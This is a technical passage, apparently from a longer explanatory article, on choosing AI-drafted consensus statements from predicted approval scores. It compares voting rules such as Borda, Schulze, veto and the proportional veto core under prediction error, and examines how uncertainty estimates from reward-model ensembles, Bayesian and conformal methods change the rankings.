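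The product's ranking is also unaffected by a personal scale error, which under the mean changes how much that person counts. The product therefore suits a model that places zero reliably but stretches or compresses some people's approval. The guarantee in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements* is also unaffected by personal scale errors. It shows that the lottery with the highest product is in the "core", which means that no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to make one of its members better off and none worse off. This condition compares each person's utility only with that same person's utility under another lottery, so nobody's scale matters. In a simulation with artificial agents, the lottery with the highest product met this condition, but always choosing the statement with the highest total utility did not.

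No floor is obviously right, so an operator can compute the ranking with several floors and see what changes. In the running example, B ranks first with any floor up to 0.40 and with any added constant. Only the order of A and C changes, so a system that shows only the top statement would show B in all these cases.

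## Using predicted rankings instead of predicted scores

Zeros, floors and added constants cause problems because the product rule treats the model's scores as amounts of approval. A system can avoid these problems by ranking the statements for each person by predicted score and passing only the rankings to a voting rule.

Adding a constant to all of one person's predicted scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change that person's ranking. Using rankings therefore removes offset errors and positive scale errors under any voting rule, and it doesn't require assuming that a 0.7 means the same for two people. But a statement that gets too much credit for its length still moves up in everyone's ranking, independent noise still swaps statements with similar scores, and a negative scale error reverses a person's whole ranking.

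Rankings also omit how strongly people approve. In the running example, four people rank the statements C, B, A and the fifth ranks them A, B, C. The four prefer C to B by only 0.05 and the fifth prefers B to C by 0.45, but in a ranking each of these preferences counts the same. The table shows the results of three voting rules on the correct rankings. The Borda count gives a statement one point for every statement below it in a person's ranking. The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs and follows the majority. Veto puts first the statement that the fewest people rank last.

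| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (points) | 2 | 5 | 8 | C, B, A |
| Schulze (majorities won) | 0 | 1 | 2 | C, B, A |
| Veto (last places) | 4 | 0 | 1 | B, C, A |

Borda and Schulze choose C, which the fifth person comes close to strongly rejecting. Veto puts A last, although A has the highest minimum score, because the four people who approve of it at 0.60 prefer the other two statements. The predictions contain no errors here, so these results come from discarding the scores and are not ranking reversals.

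### The Habermas Machine

The main system that works this way is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It consists of two fine-tuned versions of the language model Chinchilla, one to write the candidate statements and one to serve as the approval model.

In the procedure Chooi and colleagues describe, the system samples 16 candidate statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and keeps only the winner under the Schulze method. It does this four times, and the members then rank the four resulting statements themselves. The Schulze method again picks the winner. Members critique the winner, the system drafts revised statements, and the members rank those too. Prediction errors can therefore affect which four of the 64 drafts the group sees, but the members' own rankings determine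 which of the four wins.

In 75 groups where one participant acted as a human mediator, members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This comparison tests the whole system, so it doesn't show whether rankings work better than scores. A statement's length also affected how participants ranked it, and an approval model trained on such data can learn the same dependence on length. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed the machine's more strongly when the analysis controlled for length.

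Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule under which very similar candidates don't split the vote. This matters when one language model writes all the drafts, since many will be near copies. The Borda count doesn't have this property. Suppose three people prefer X to Y and two prefer Y to X, so X wins by 3 points to 2. If we add a copy of Y that everyone ranks just below Y, X gets 6 points and Y gets 7, so Y wins although nobody has changed their mind.

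The Schulze method avoids this only if everyone ranks the copies next to each other. Chooi and colleagues point out that near copies can still affect the result. Prediction errors probably make such cases common, because the model may place another statement between two copies in a person's predicted ranking even if that person considers them interchangeable.

### Errors in a predicted ranking

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct study of voting rules under prediction error. It describes work with a non-profit that must decide which organisation receives each donation of food. The researchers collected about 100 pairwise comparisons from each participating donor, recipient, volunteer and employee, and trained a model of each person's preferences. When a donation arrives, the models predict how each person would rank hundreds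 of possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The researchers wanted a rule that would probably give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

To describe the errors, they use the Mallows model, a standard probability model for rankings. Let d be the number of pairs that a predicted ranking puts in a different order from the person's true ranking. The probability of that predicted ranking is

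$$\Pr[\text{predicted}\mid\text{true}]=\frac{\varphi^{d}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, the prediction is almost always right, and near 1, it is almost random. Most uses of the model assume one correct ranking that everybody perceives imperfectly. Here each person has their own true ranking, and the noise is the learning algorithm's.

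The models in the food project predicted about 90% of pairwise comparisons correctly. Under the Mallows model, two neighbours in a person's ranking come out in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), so one could set this to 0.9 and get φ = 0.11. But the test pairs were not all neighbours, and distant pairs are easier. Kahng and colleagues therefore suppose that the measured accuracy q applies to the first and the k-th items in a person's ranking, which gives

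$$q=\frac{k}{1-\varphi^{k}}-\frac{k-1}{1-\varphi^{k-1}}.$$

They don't claim that real test pairs look like this, only that some value of k gives the right amount of noise. The value of k matters a great deal. If the 90% accuracy is for statements ranked first and tenth, φ is about 0.71, and the model orders adjacent statements correctly only 58% of the time. A model with a reported accuracy of 90% can therefore be little better than chance at ordering statements that a person likes almost equally.

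### Why the Borda count is robust

Kahng and colleagues' first theorem says that the Borda count rarely reverses two options whose average scores are far enough apart. For any accuracy above one half and any small number η, there is a constant T with the following property. If the true average Borda scores of two options differ by at least 2s, where s is at least T·k·log k, the predicted rankings put them in the right order with probability at least

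$$1-\eta^{n}.$$

The probability of a reversal therefore falls exponentially with the number of people, n.

The proof starts with one person. The chance that the model places an option at least s positions too low in their ranking is at most φˢ/(1 − φ), and the same limit holds for placing it too high. For the average over n people to be off by s, the individual errors must add up to ns positions. Because the errors are independent, any particular way of dividing these positions among the people has a probability of at most φⁿˢ/(1 − φ)ⁿ. The number of ways to divide them also grows exponentially with n, but when s is large enough the probability shrinks faster. Two options that are 2s apart can change places only if at least one of their averages is off by s, so

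$$\Pr[\text{wrong order}]\le 2\left(\frac{2e\,(n+ns-1)}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\varphi^{s}}{1-\varphi}\right)^{n}.$$

For a group of five with φ = 0.11, this formula puts the risk of a reversal at no more than 0.3% when two statements are four positions apart on average. With φ = 0.71 and 16 statements, the bound is above 1 for every possible gap and group size, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a system like the Habermas Machine, though Borda may still work well.

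Simulations suggest that the Borda count can still order pairs of options correctly when the rankings are noisy, at least in larger groups. Kahng and colleagues used 100 voters and 40 options, and drew the true rankings from either a single population or a mixture of two populations with opposite preferences. They then added noise to the rankings, varying the noise parameter φ from 0.1 to 0.9. With a single population and φ up to 0.3, the Borda count reversed no pairs. It made mistakes at higher noise levels, but in every setting these became much rarer as the gap between two options' average Borda scores grew. The simulations tested only the Borda count, so they don't show how much worse another rule would have done.

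### How noise reverses a majority

The second theorem concerns rules that follow pairwise majorities whenever these form a consistent order. One such rule is the Schulze method, which departs from pairwise majorities only when they form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Kahng and colleagues prove that, for any amount of noise, there are groups with large majorities on every pair for which such a rule will almost certainly reverse two options if the group is big enough.

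Their counterexample has two kinds of voter. The larger part of the group ranks X first and Y second. The rest rank Y first and X last, and everyone agrees on the order of the other options. X has a majority over every other option, so it should win. But the model often swaps options that are next to each other in a voter's ranking, so it often puts Y above X for X's supporters. It almost never swaps X and Y for the other voters, who rank them at opposite ends. X therefore loses many votes because of the noise and gains hardly any.

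Suppose there are 16 statements, φ is 0.71 and 80% of the group prefers X to Y. The model ranks X above Y for 58% of these supporters and about 2% of the opponents, so on average only 47% of the predicted rankings favour X. X therefore narrowly loses to Y, and this loss becomes more certain as the group grows. With φ = 0.11, the reversal happens only if the true majority for X is below about 56%.

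The Borda count avoids the reversal because it already puts Y first under the true rankings. Y averages 14.2 points and X averages 12.0, since 20% of members rank Y first and the rest rank it second. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that the two theorems aren't directly comparable, because Borda and majority rules measure the gap between options differently. A group looking for common ground may also prefer Y. The noise makes the Schulze method violate its own principle, but in this case the result is arguably better for the group.

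### What the noise model assumes

Both theorems assume that the errors for different people are independent. If the model instead moves a well-written statement up by five positions in everyone's ranking, the average is also off by five. If this happens to one statement in ten, the risk stays at 10% however large the group is, so the exponential guarantee no longer holds.

The theorems also assume the same φ for everyone. The proof for Borda only uses an upper limit on each person's noise, so it should still work with the φ of the worst-predicted person, but it would require a larger gap. It doesn't cover anyone whose preferences the model predicts no better than chance. Rankings remove the unequal weights caused by scale errors, but unequal noise can still give people unequal weights. If someone's predicted ranking is random, every statement gets the same number of Borda points from them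 on average, so they effectively lose their vote. If the model predicts their preferences worse than chance, as GPO did for minority users in the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, their predicted ranking counts against their actual preferences.

A further assumption is that all neighbours in a ranking are equally easy to confuse, but a model that predicts scores is more likely to confuse two statements when the person likes them almost equally. Suppose the scores in the running example contain independent normal noise with σ = 0.15. Each of the four contented people then appears to prefer B to C about 41% of the time, but the fifth appears to prefer C to B only 2% of the time. In a group of 1,000 with the same proportions, an average of 48% of the predicted rankings put C above B, compared with 80% of the true ones, and B wins a majority against C about 94% of the time. C's average Borda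 score falls from 1.6 to 1.24 and B's rises from 1.0 to 1.32, which puts B ahead.

Noise often flips weak preferences but rarely flips strong ones, so the predicted rankings contain some information about strength of approval. As a result, both voting rules choose B, the statement with the highest mean approval. This reverses the result from the true rankings, but a group that wanted the highest mean approval would welcome it. The example also shows that Borda can go wrong when there are only a few statements, because three statements are too few to produce the wide gaps that the theorem requires.

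### Veto and the minimum

Neither Borda nor Schulze aims to protect the least satisfied person. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) asked which voting rule best protects that person when people submit their true rankings but not the strength of their approval. They studied positional rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a person's ranking, and assumed that everyone's approvals are independent draws from the same distribution.

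The best points for each place depend on the welfare function. If approvals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Borda count maximises the expected mean. Under the product rule, the best points for a place in large groups are the average logarithm of the approval that people give to the statement they rank there. With 16 evenly spread approvals, the drop in points from second-last to last place is then 15 times the drop from first to second. Armstrong and Mattei prove that, under the minimum rule, veto outperforms every other positional rule for large groups, and no voting rule of any kind does substantially better on average as the group grows.

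Veto works under these assumptions because a statement's lowest approval nearly always comes from somebody who ranks it last. The more last places a statement has, the lower its minimum is likely to be. But the benefit is small. With 16 statements and evenly spread approvals, the lowest approval among K people who rank a statement last averages 1/(16K + 1), which is 0.015 for four people and 0.008 for eight. In a large group, almost every statement has somebody who dislikes it, so the minimum is close to zero whichever statement wins.

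In small groups, veto leaves many statements tied. Five people can rank at most five of 16 statements last, so at least 11 tie for first. A person can also rank a statement last without rejecting it, as statement A in the running example shows.

Neither Armstrong and Mattei nor Kahng and colleagues examine veto with predicted rankings. Kahng and colleagues expect that their theorem for Borda extends to positional rules whose points fall with every place, but veto gives the same points to every place except the last. The Mallows model allows a rough calculation. The probability that the model predicts a person's true last choice among m statements to be last is

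$$\frac{1-\varphi}{1-\varphi^{m}}.$$

With 16 statements, the predicted ranking puts a person's true last choice in last place 89% of the time when φ = 0.11, but only 29% of the time when φ = 0.71. At φ = 0.71, it puts their true second-last choice there 20% of the time.

This can cause large reversals. Suppose everyone ranks statement Q second-last, while 30% of the group ranks statement P last and the others rank it first. Q has no last places, so veto correctly ranks it above P. With φ = 0.71, the predicted rankings on average put Q last for 20% of the group and P last for 9%. Veto then ranks P above Q, and this mistake becomes more likely as the group grows. With φ = 0.11, the predicted rankings on average put Q last for 10% and P last for 27%, so veto still ranks Q above P.

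Veto is therefore less sensitive to individual prediction errors than the minimum rule. One badly predicted person can change a statement's count of last places by only one, which rarely matters in a group of 100, whereas under the minimum rule the same person can determine a statement's score. But veto uses only the last place in each ranking, so accurate predictions of the other places can't make up for an error there. It should be more reliable when people clearly reject one statement, since a wide gap in approval is easier to predict than the order of several statements that a person dislikes about equally.

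### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues object to the Schulze method in the Habermas Machine because it lets even a slight majority override a minority. They imagine a language model that produces 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. If members regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, Schulze selects it. Schulze's protection against copies makes this worse, because it treats the 99 neutral summaries as a single option. Under the proportional veto core, in which a group's power to block statements grows with its size, even a small minority can block the insulting statement because that statement is only one of the 100 drafts.

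The researchers measure how far a statement is from this ideal by its "critical ε", roughly the fraction of voters that one must ignore in each coalition so that no coalition can block the statement. Statements inside the core have a critical ε of zero. The researchers tested several rules on six political topics, with a language model playing 100 voters who ranked 100 statements. Each rule saw only 20 voters and 20 statements, but the winner's critical ε was calculated for all 100 voters and statements. The rule designed for the core, Veto by Consumption, has voters remove their least favourite statements at equal speed. The table gives the average critical ε for three of the topics, as a percentage of voters.

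| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by Consumption | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 2.33 | 0.63 |
| Plurality (most first places) | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.58 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 1.08 | 0.82 |

Among the standard rules, Borda came closest to the core on all six topics, and the rules ranked in the same order on datasets of real preferences. But the difference between Borda and Schulze is small. Even on abortion, Schulze's choice would be in the core if one ignored about 1% of the voters in each coalition. The argument against Schulze depends more on its worst case than on these averages.

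The experiment treats the simulated rankings as the voters' true preferences, so it doesn't test prediction error. But the definition of the core implies a limit on the harm such error can do. Suppose the model gets the rankings of a fraction δ of the group wrong and everyone else's right. If a coalition could block a statement under the true rankings even after losing a fraction δ of the group, its correctly predicted members can also block it under the predicted rankings, because their preferences are unchanged and there are still enough of them. A statement in the predicted core therefore has a true critical ε of at most δ.

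In a group of 100, one mispredicted person can thus raise the critical ε by no more than 0.01. In a group of five, the limit is 0.20, which equals the share of the group that entitles a single dissenter to block three of 16 statements. The limit therefore does not protect that dissenter if the model mispredicts them. The same problem arises in larger groups when the mispredicted people all belong to one small minority.

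The core is still less sensitive to prediction errors than veto because it doesn't matter which of a person's three vetoes falls on the statement they like least. Under the Mallows model with φ = 0.71, that statement is among their predicted bottom three 64% of the time, but is predicted last only 29% of the time. Systematic underestimates also do less harm under the core than under the minimum rule. A person whose predicted scores are all much too low may determine every statement's minimum, but they get only three vetoes under the core.

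### Combining true rankings with predicted scores

If people have ranked the statements themselves, as in the Habermas Machine's final vote, predicted scores could add what rankings leave out, which is how strongly people approve of each statement. In *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025) studied how much a voting rule can gain from such scores if they may be wrong. After scaling each person's approvals to add up to 1, they compare the highest possible total approval with the total for the rule's choice in the worst case. With true rankings alone, the best deterministic rule can miss the highest total by a factor that grows with the square of the number of statements, m. Correct predictions can reduce this factor, but if a deterministic rule also limits the loss from wrong predictions, its worst-case factor with correct ones is still at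 least m − 1. For example, suppose that equal parts of the group each have a different favourite and that everyone ranks the same statement O second. If people like O as much as their favourite, O is by far the best choice, but if they care only about their favourite, O is worthless. The rankings are identical in both cases, so choosing O means relying on the predicted scores. For the four statements in the Habermas Machine's final vote, m − 1 is 3. Choosing at random between the best statement according to the predictions and the winner of a good ranking rule avoids this problem, since on average it achieves at least half the total approval of either.

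## Ranking with the model's uncertainty included

An approval model usually gives one number for each person and statement, although it may have plenty of data on one person and almost none on another. A prediction of 0.60 can mean that the person's approval is almost certainly close to 0.60, or that the model has too little information to predict whether they like the statement. To treat these cases differently, a ranking system needs a second number, the spread, which indicates how far the true approval is likely to be from the prediction. In the following examples, the spread is a standard deviation.

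### Where the spread comes from

The most common source of uncertainty estimates is an ensemble, a set of approval models that learn the same task from different random starting points or different parts of the data. If five models predict 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75 for one person and statement, the ensemble's prediction is their average, 0.60, and the spread is their standard deviation, 0.11. Training several large models is expensive, so many researchers use one language model and add several small networks that each turn its output into a score. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty methods for ordinary reward models, and its experiments suggest that the language model's size and initial training affect the results most.

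An ensemble's spread is small whenever its models agree, even if they are all wrong. Hossain and colleagues' judges made correlated errors even when only the random seed differed, and approval models that all overrate long texts would likewise make similar wrong predictions. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also imprecise. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, calculate that with five models, the estimated variance is typically off by 71% of the true variance.

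Bayesian methods use a single model but treat its parameters as uncertain. They produce a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the parameter values given the data. If the model's score is a weighted sum of a text's features φ, and Σ is the posterior covariance matrix of the weights, the standard deviation of the score is √(φᵀΣφ), which is larger for texts unlike those that people have rated.

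Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, estimate a distribution for each person's tastes. Their model turns each of the person's past comparisons into a rough estimate with its own variance σⱼ², and combines them by

$$\sigma_{\text{person}}^2=\frac{1}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

Three comparisons with a spread of 0.9 each give a combined spread of 0.52, and twelve give 0.26. The formula has no term for contradictions between comparisons, so the model can account for mixed tastes only by giving each comparison a larger variance. A ranking system could turn such a distribution into a spread of approvals by repeatedly drawing tastes from it and scoring every statement with each draw.

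Conformal intervals require no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Suppose a team keeps 99 ratings out of training and computes the model's absolute error on each. The 90th smallest error, say 0.25, becomes the half-width of a 90% interval around every new prediction. The interval contains the new rating at least 90% of the time on average, if the new cases come from the same source as the 99. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version whose width varies between texts. Its model predicts many quantiles of the rating, and the held-out ratings determine how many of the bands between quantiles the interval must include.

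A conformal interval has to cover the next rating, including hasty clicks, so it is wider than the uncertainty about what the person actually endorses. An ensemble's spread is too narrow if it leaves out errors that its models share.

One can also ask a language model for an interval. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) includes a procedure that does this and then draws a score at random from the interval. The procedure does not ensure that the interval is wide enough.

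Disagreement within an ensemble sometimes represents differences between people rather than the model's uncertainty. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims for an ensemble in which the share of reward functions that prefer a response matches the share of people who do. Treating disagreement among these reward functions as uncertainty about one person would make everybody look unpredictable on any controversial question.

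### What a calibrated spread means

A spread is calibrated if, on the whole, true approvals are as far from the predictions as the spread implies. If the errors are normally distributed, about 68% of true approvals should be within one spread of the prediction and 95% within two.

Good calibration on average can hide bad calibration for a minority. If 90% intervals contain the truth 94% of the time for nine-tenths of the population and 54% of the time for the rest, the overall figure is still 90%. The minimum and the product are most sensitive to people with low approval, who may well be in that last tenth. Pan and colleagues prove that their intervals become accurate for each individual input, but only with unlimited calibration data and a model that has learned the true distribution of ratings. A separate 90% conformal interval for each person needs at least nine of that person's ratings,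 and with exactly nine, its half-width is the largest of the nine prediction errors.

Researchers often test calibration on pairs instead. In pairs where the model gives one response an 80% chance of winning, that response should win about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed win rates. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's ratings of chatbot responses, Lee and colleagues report an error of 0.027 for their model, compared with 0.084 for a model that gives everyone the same scores. On one of two versions of a dataset of summaries, their model's error was slightly higher, at 0.122 against 0.116. The comparison model lacks both personal scores and uncertainty, so the gain on PRISM can't be attributed to uncertainty alone.

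Like pairwise accuracy, pairwise calibration doesn't detect uncertainty about a person's offset. Some ensembles don't show this uncertainty either. For example, the training loss in *RewardUQ* includes a penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair to average zero, so the models agree on the level of the scores without any evidence about how satisfied the person is. A system that uses the minimum therefore has to check its spreads against absolute ratings.

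### Five ways to use the spread

A ranking system can include uncertainty at different points in the calculation. In the table, k is a number the operator chooses, usually 1 or 2.

| Procedure | How it scores a statement |
|---|---|
| Expected approvals | Average each person's possible approvals, then apply the welfare function to these averages |
| Expected welfare | Draw a possible approval for every person, apply the welfare function, repeat many times and average the scores |
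| Personal lower bounds | Subtract k times each person's spread from their expected approval, then apply the welfare function |
| Lower bound on the score | Draw welfare scores in the same way as for expected welfare, then subtract k times their spread from their average |
| Certainty weights | Give each person a weight that falls as their spread grows, then combine the weighted predictions |

Under the mean rule, expected approvals and expected welfare always give the same result, because the order of averaging doesn't matter. Lower bounds, however, give different results when applied to each person than when applied to the final score. Suppose five people each have a predicted approval of 0.60 with an independent spread of 0.15. With k = 1, taking each person's lower bound first gives a mean of 0.45. But independent errors partly cancel, so the mean has a spread of only 0.067, and its lower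 bound is 0.53.

The choice matters more under the minimum rule. Take statements A and B from the running example, but suppose their approvals are expectations rather than known values. The model's expected approval of A is 0.60 for each of the five people, with an independent spread of 0.15. Its expected approval of B is 0.50 for one person and 0.90 for each of the other four, with a spread of 0.05.

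| Procedure under the minimum rule | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected approvals | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Expected welfare | 0.43 | 0.50 | B |
| Personal lower bounds, k = 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Tie |
| Personal lower bounds, k = 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |
| Lower bound on the score, k = 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | B |

The expected minimum of A is 0.43 because any of the five uncertain people could have a low approval. For B, the same person is nearly always the lowest, so the expected minimum stays at 0.50. The table omits certainty weights because they don't apply to a minimum, and they wouldn't change the mean since all five people are equally uncertain about each statement.

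Expected welfare costs little once the model has produced its predictions. With 1,000 draws, the random error in A's average minimum is about 0.003.

### Why the expected minimum is lower

As with noisy predictions, the minimum in any draw is at most the approval of the person with the lowest expected approval, so the same holds on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_i u_i\Bigr]\le \min_i \mathbb{E}[u_i].$$

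This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For a concave function W, the average of W(u) is at most W evaluated at the average of u. A function is concave if the score of any weighted average of two sets of approvals is at least the same weighted average of their scores. Every rule in the isoelastic family is concave, so expected welfare is at most the welfare of expected approvals. The two are equal when welfare is the mean approval.

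Suppose an ensemble has two models. One predicts approval of 0.80 for Ann and 0.40 for Ben, and the other predicts 0.40 for Ann and 0.80 for Ben. Both people have an expected approval of 0.60, but the lower prediction is 0.40 in both models, so the expected minimum is 0.40. If one model instead predicted 0.80 for both people and the other predicted 0.40 for both, the expected approvals would still be 0.60, but the expected minimum would rise to 0.60.

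The draws must therefore preserve how people's errors are related. With an ensemble, each draw should use one model's predictions for the whole group, rather than combining one model's prediction for Ann with another's for Ben. Separate conformal intervals don't show how the errors are related, so drawing from them requires assuming a correlation. In the example, B has the higher expected minimum unless the errors for A have a correlation above about 0.67.

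Here the predictions are all 0.60 and the true approvals vary around them, so a minimum of 0.60 is too high. This differs from the similar-looking downward bias of a noisy minimum, where the predicted minimum was too low because the predictions varied around true approvals that were all 0.60. Drawing approvals around a prediction makes sense if the prediction is the average of what the person might think. If the predictions already vary more than the true approvals do, drawing more approvals around them counts the noise twice.

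With known approvals, the product, the geometric mean and the average logarithm all rank statements in the same order, but their averages over uncertain approvals may rank them differently. This happens, for example, when everyone is certain to approve of one statement at 0.50, while for another there is an equal chance that everyone approves at 0.70 or that everyone approves at 0.20.

| Score that the system averages | Certain 0.50 | 0.70 or 0.20 |
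|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Plain product of five approvals | 0.031 | 0.084 |

The plain product ranks the uncertain statement first because 0.70 to the fifth power is so much larger than 0.50 to the fifth power. Leaving out the n-th root therefore changes how the ranking treats risk. Averaging logarithms favours the certain statement even more strongly than the geometric mean does, and it gives a statement a score of minus infinity if there is any chance that somebody's approval is exactly zero.

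### Equality of prospects or equality of results

The choice between expected approvals and expected welfare is an old question in welfare economics. The ex ante view applies the concern for equality to people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while the ex post view applies it to each possible outcome and then averages over them.

The economist Peter Diamond raised the issue in 1967 as an objection to Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. Suppose only one of two people, Ann and Ben, can have a benefit that is worth 1 to either of them. We can give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. The expected total is 1 in both cases, so a sum of utilities ranks them equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. The minimum of expected approvals is 0 if Ann gets the benefit for certain and 0.5 with the coin toss, so it also ranks the coin toss higher.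 The expected minimum is 0 either way, because one person always gets nothing.

An awkward consequence of the ex ante view, though, is that it can favour an arrangement that the minimum rule is certain to reject once the outcome is known. If the alternative to the coin toss gives both people 0.40 for certain, the minimum of expected approvals favours the coin toss, by 0.50 to 0.40. But however the coin lands, the loser has 0, so the minimum rule applied to the result favours the alternative.

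Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010) that if we would prefer one option whatever turned out to be true, we should prefer it now. He proposed finding, for each possible outcome, the level of wellbeing that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then averaging these levels. The isoelastic formula produces such a level, because a group whose members all approve at 0.60 scores 0.60 for every α. Expected welfare with that formula therefore applies Fleurbaey's criterion. Under this criterion, the product rule should use the geometric mean rather than the plain product, because only the geometric mean is a level of this kind.

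For a consensus statement, the difference can be large. If each of five people independently has an 80% chance of approving of a statement at 0.95 and a 20% chance of approving at 0.05, everyone's expected approval is 0.77. Ranking by the minimum of expected approvals therefore puts this statement well above one that all five are known to approve of at 0.60. But there is a 67% chance that at least one person almost completely rejects it, so the expected minimum is only 0.34.

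Diamond's argument seems weak in this setting. Ben gets something from a coin toss because he really might win. The group members already have their opinions, and the uncertainty is only in the model, so a person who rejects the statement never had a chance of liking it. For the same reason, the members wouldn't see the riskier statement as a gamble, so it matters little that everyone's expected approval is higher for it. Expected approvals are easier to defend when the same group uses the system for many questions, since someone who does badly on one may do well on the next. This doesn't help a person whose approval the model mispredicts every time.

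Expected welfare is still neutral towards risk in the final score. If the model is certain that four people approve of a statement at 0.95 and only the fifth person is uncertain, with the same 80% and 20% chances, the expected minimum is 0.77. The statement therefore ranks above one with a certain score of 0.60, despite a one-in-five chance that the fifth person almost totally rejects it. A group that finds this chance too high needs to rank by a lower bound on the score. With k = 1, that bound is 0.41, which puts the certain statement first.

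### The person the model understands least

Personal lower bounds can push a statement down the ranking because the prediction for one person is very uncertain. Suppose statement D has a predicted approval of 0.60 for each of five people, with a spread of 0.05 for four of them and 0.30 for the fifth. Statement E has a predicted approval of 0.45 for each person, with a spread of 0.10. With k = 1, D's lowest bound is 0.30 and E's is 0.35, so E ranks first even though its predicted approval is lower for everyone. Ranking by the expected minimum puts D first, with about 0.45 to E's 0.33.

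If the fifth person's spread is the same for every statement, subtracting it has the same effect as an offset error. The ranking under the mean rule doesn't change. Under the minimum rule, however, the fifth person may become pivotal for every statement, and the ranking then depends only on that person's predictions, which are the least reliable in the group.

The model may have missed a strong objection from a person it predicts poorly, which is a fair reason to protect that person and be cautious about D. But a lower bound favours statements for which the model's predictions about that person are certain, and these are not necessarily the statements the person likes. A small k or a cap on the deduction limits the veto. Asking the person to rate the statements would also help, because their ratings would replace the model's guesses.

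Certainty weights have the opposite effect and can silence the same person. Pan and colleagues use weights of the form

$$w=\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance}+\text{noise variance}}$$

to reduce the influence of unreliable scores when training a language model. Apply these weights to the people in the running example, with a signal variance of 0.04, a spread of 0.05 for the four contented people and a spread of 0.30 for the fifth. The four get weights of 0.94 and the fifth gets 0.31. The weighted mean is then 0.87 for B and 0.88 for C, so C comes first. With equal weights, B leads by 0.82 to 0.77.

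Pan and colleagues' conversion from intervals to noise would lower the fifth person's weight further. They divide the full width of the interval by the normal quantile, when they should divide half the width. For a normal distribution, this doubles the standard deviation and so quadruples the noise variance. If the signal variance is unchanged, a score that should get a weight of 0.5 gets 0.2.

Giving Ben less weight because the model is less certain about his approval makes the total less noisy, but it turns the total into an estimate of approval among the people the model can predict well. Weighting by certainty works when several instruments measure the same thing. If one thermometer in a room is unreliable, the others still measure the room's temperature. But Ann's approval is not a measurement of Ben's, so it can't replace his. A nearly random prediction doesn't represent Ben either,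 but it is better to keep his weight and show that the result is uncertain.

It is also easy to mistake an unusual person for an unreliable one. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model the choices of PRISM's 1,500 participants with one shared reward function and a "rationality" scale that depends on each person's background. The scale is higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, and lower for people who are unsure whether they have used language models. They interpret a scale at or below zero as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". But someone whose preferences consistently differ from the shared reward function would also get a low or negative scale. Weighting people by this scale would therefore reduce the influence of dissenters, even those who answered carefully.

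All the procedures except expected approvals also depend on spreads that may be wrong. In the example of A and B, B has the higher expected minimum only if the spread for A is above about 0.086. If the true spread is 0.15 but the ensemble's estimate is 0.05, A's expected minimum is calculated as 0.54, and A ranks first instead of B. As with the choice of floor under the product rule, the operator can recompute the ranking with the estimated spreads halved and doubled to see whether the top statement changes.

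### One formula for caution

Research on reward models has mostly used uncertainty for a different purpose, to keep a language model from learning to exploit a reward model's errors when it trains to get high scores. Researchers lower the score of a response when the reward models in an ensemble give it different scores. They may use the lowest score in the ensemble, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

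Hahami and colleagues show that these rules are versions of one formula. They imagine an opponent who can replace the believed distribution p of a score r with a worse distribution Q, but pays a price of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from p. The cautious score is the worst that the opponent can achieve:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\bigr\}=-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

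The opponent's best choice multiplies the probability of each score r by e^(−r/β), which shifts weight towards low scores. Substituting this choice gives the expression on the right. If β is very large, the penalty for changing the probabilities outweighs any gain, and the result is the average. As β approaches zero, the opponent can put all the weight on the lowest score in the ensemble. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), the average minus a variance penalty.

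If vⱼ = e^(rⱼ) for each model j in the ensemble, the cautious score is the logarithm of the isoelastic welfare function applied to the v's, with α = 1 + 1/β. The formula that expresses aversion to inequality between people can therefore also express caution about which model is right. A system for consensus statements needs both, and it has to apply the caution either to each person's approval or to the group's score. This choice makes no difference if the system takes the minimum over both models and people, since the result is always the lowest prediction for any person by any model. Under the mean rule, taking the worst model separately for each person is stricter than taking the worst model for the whole group.

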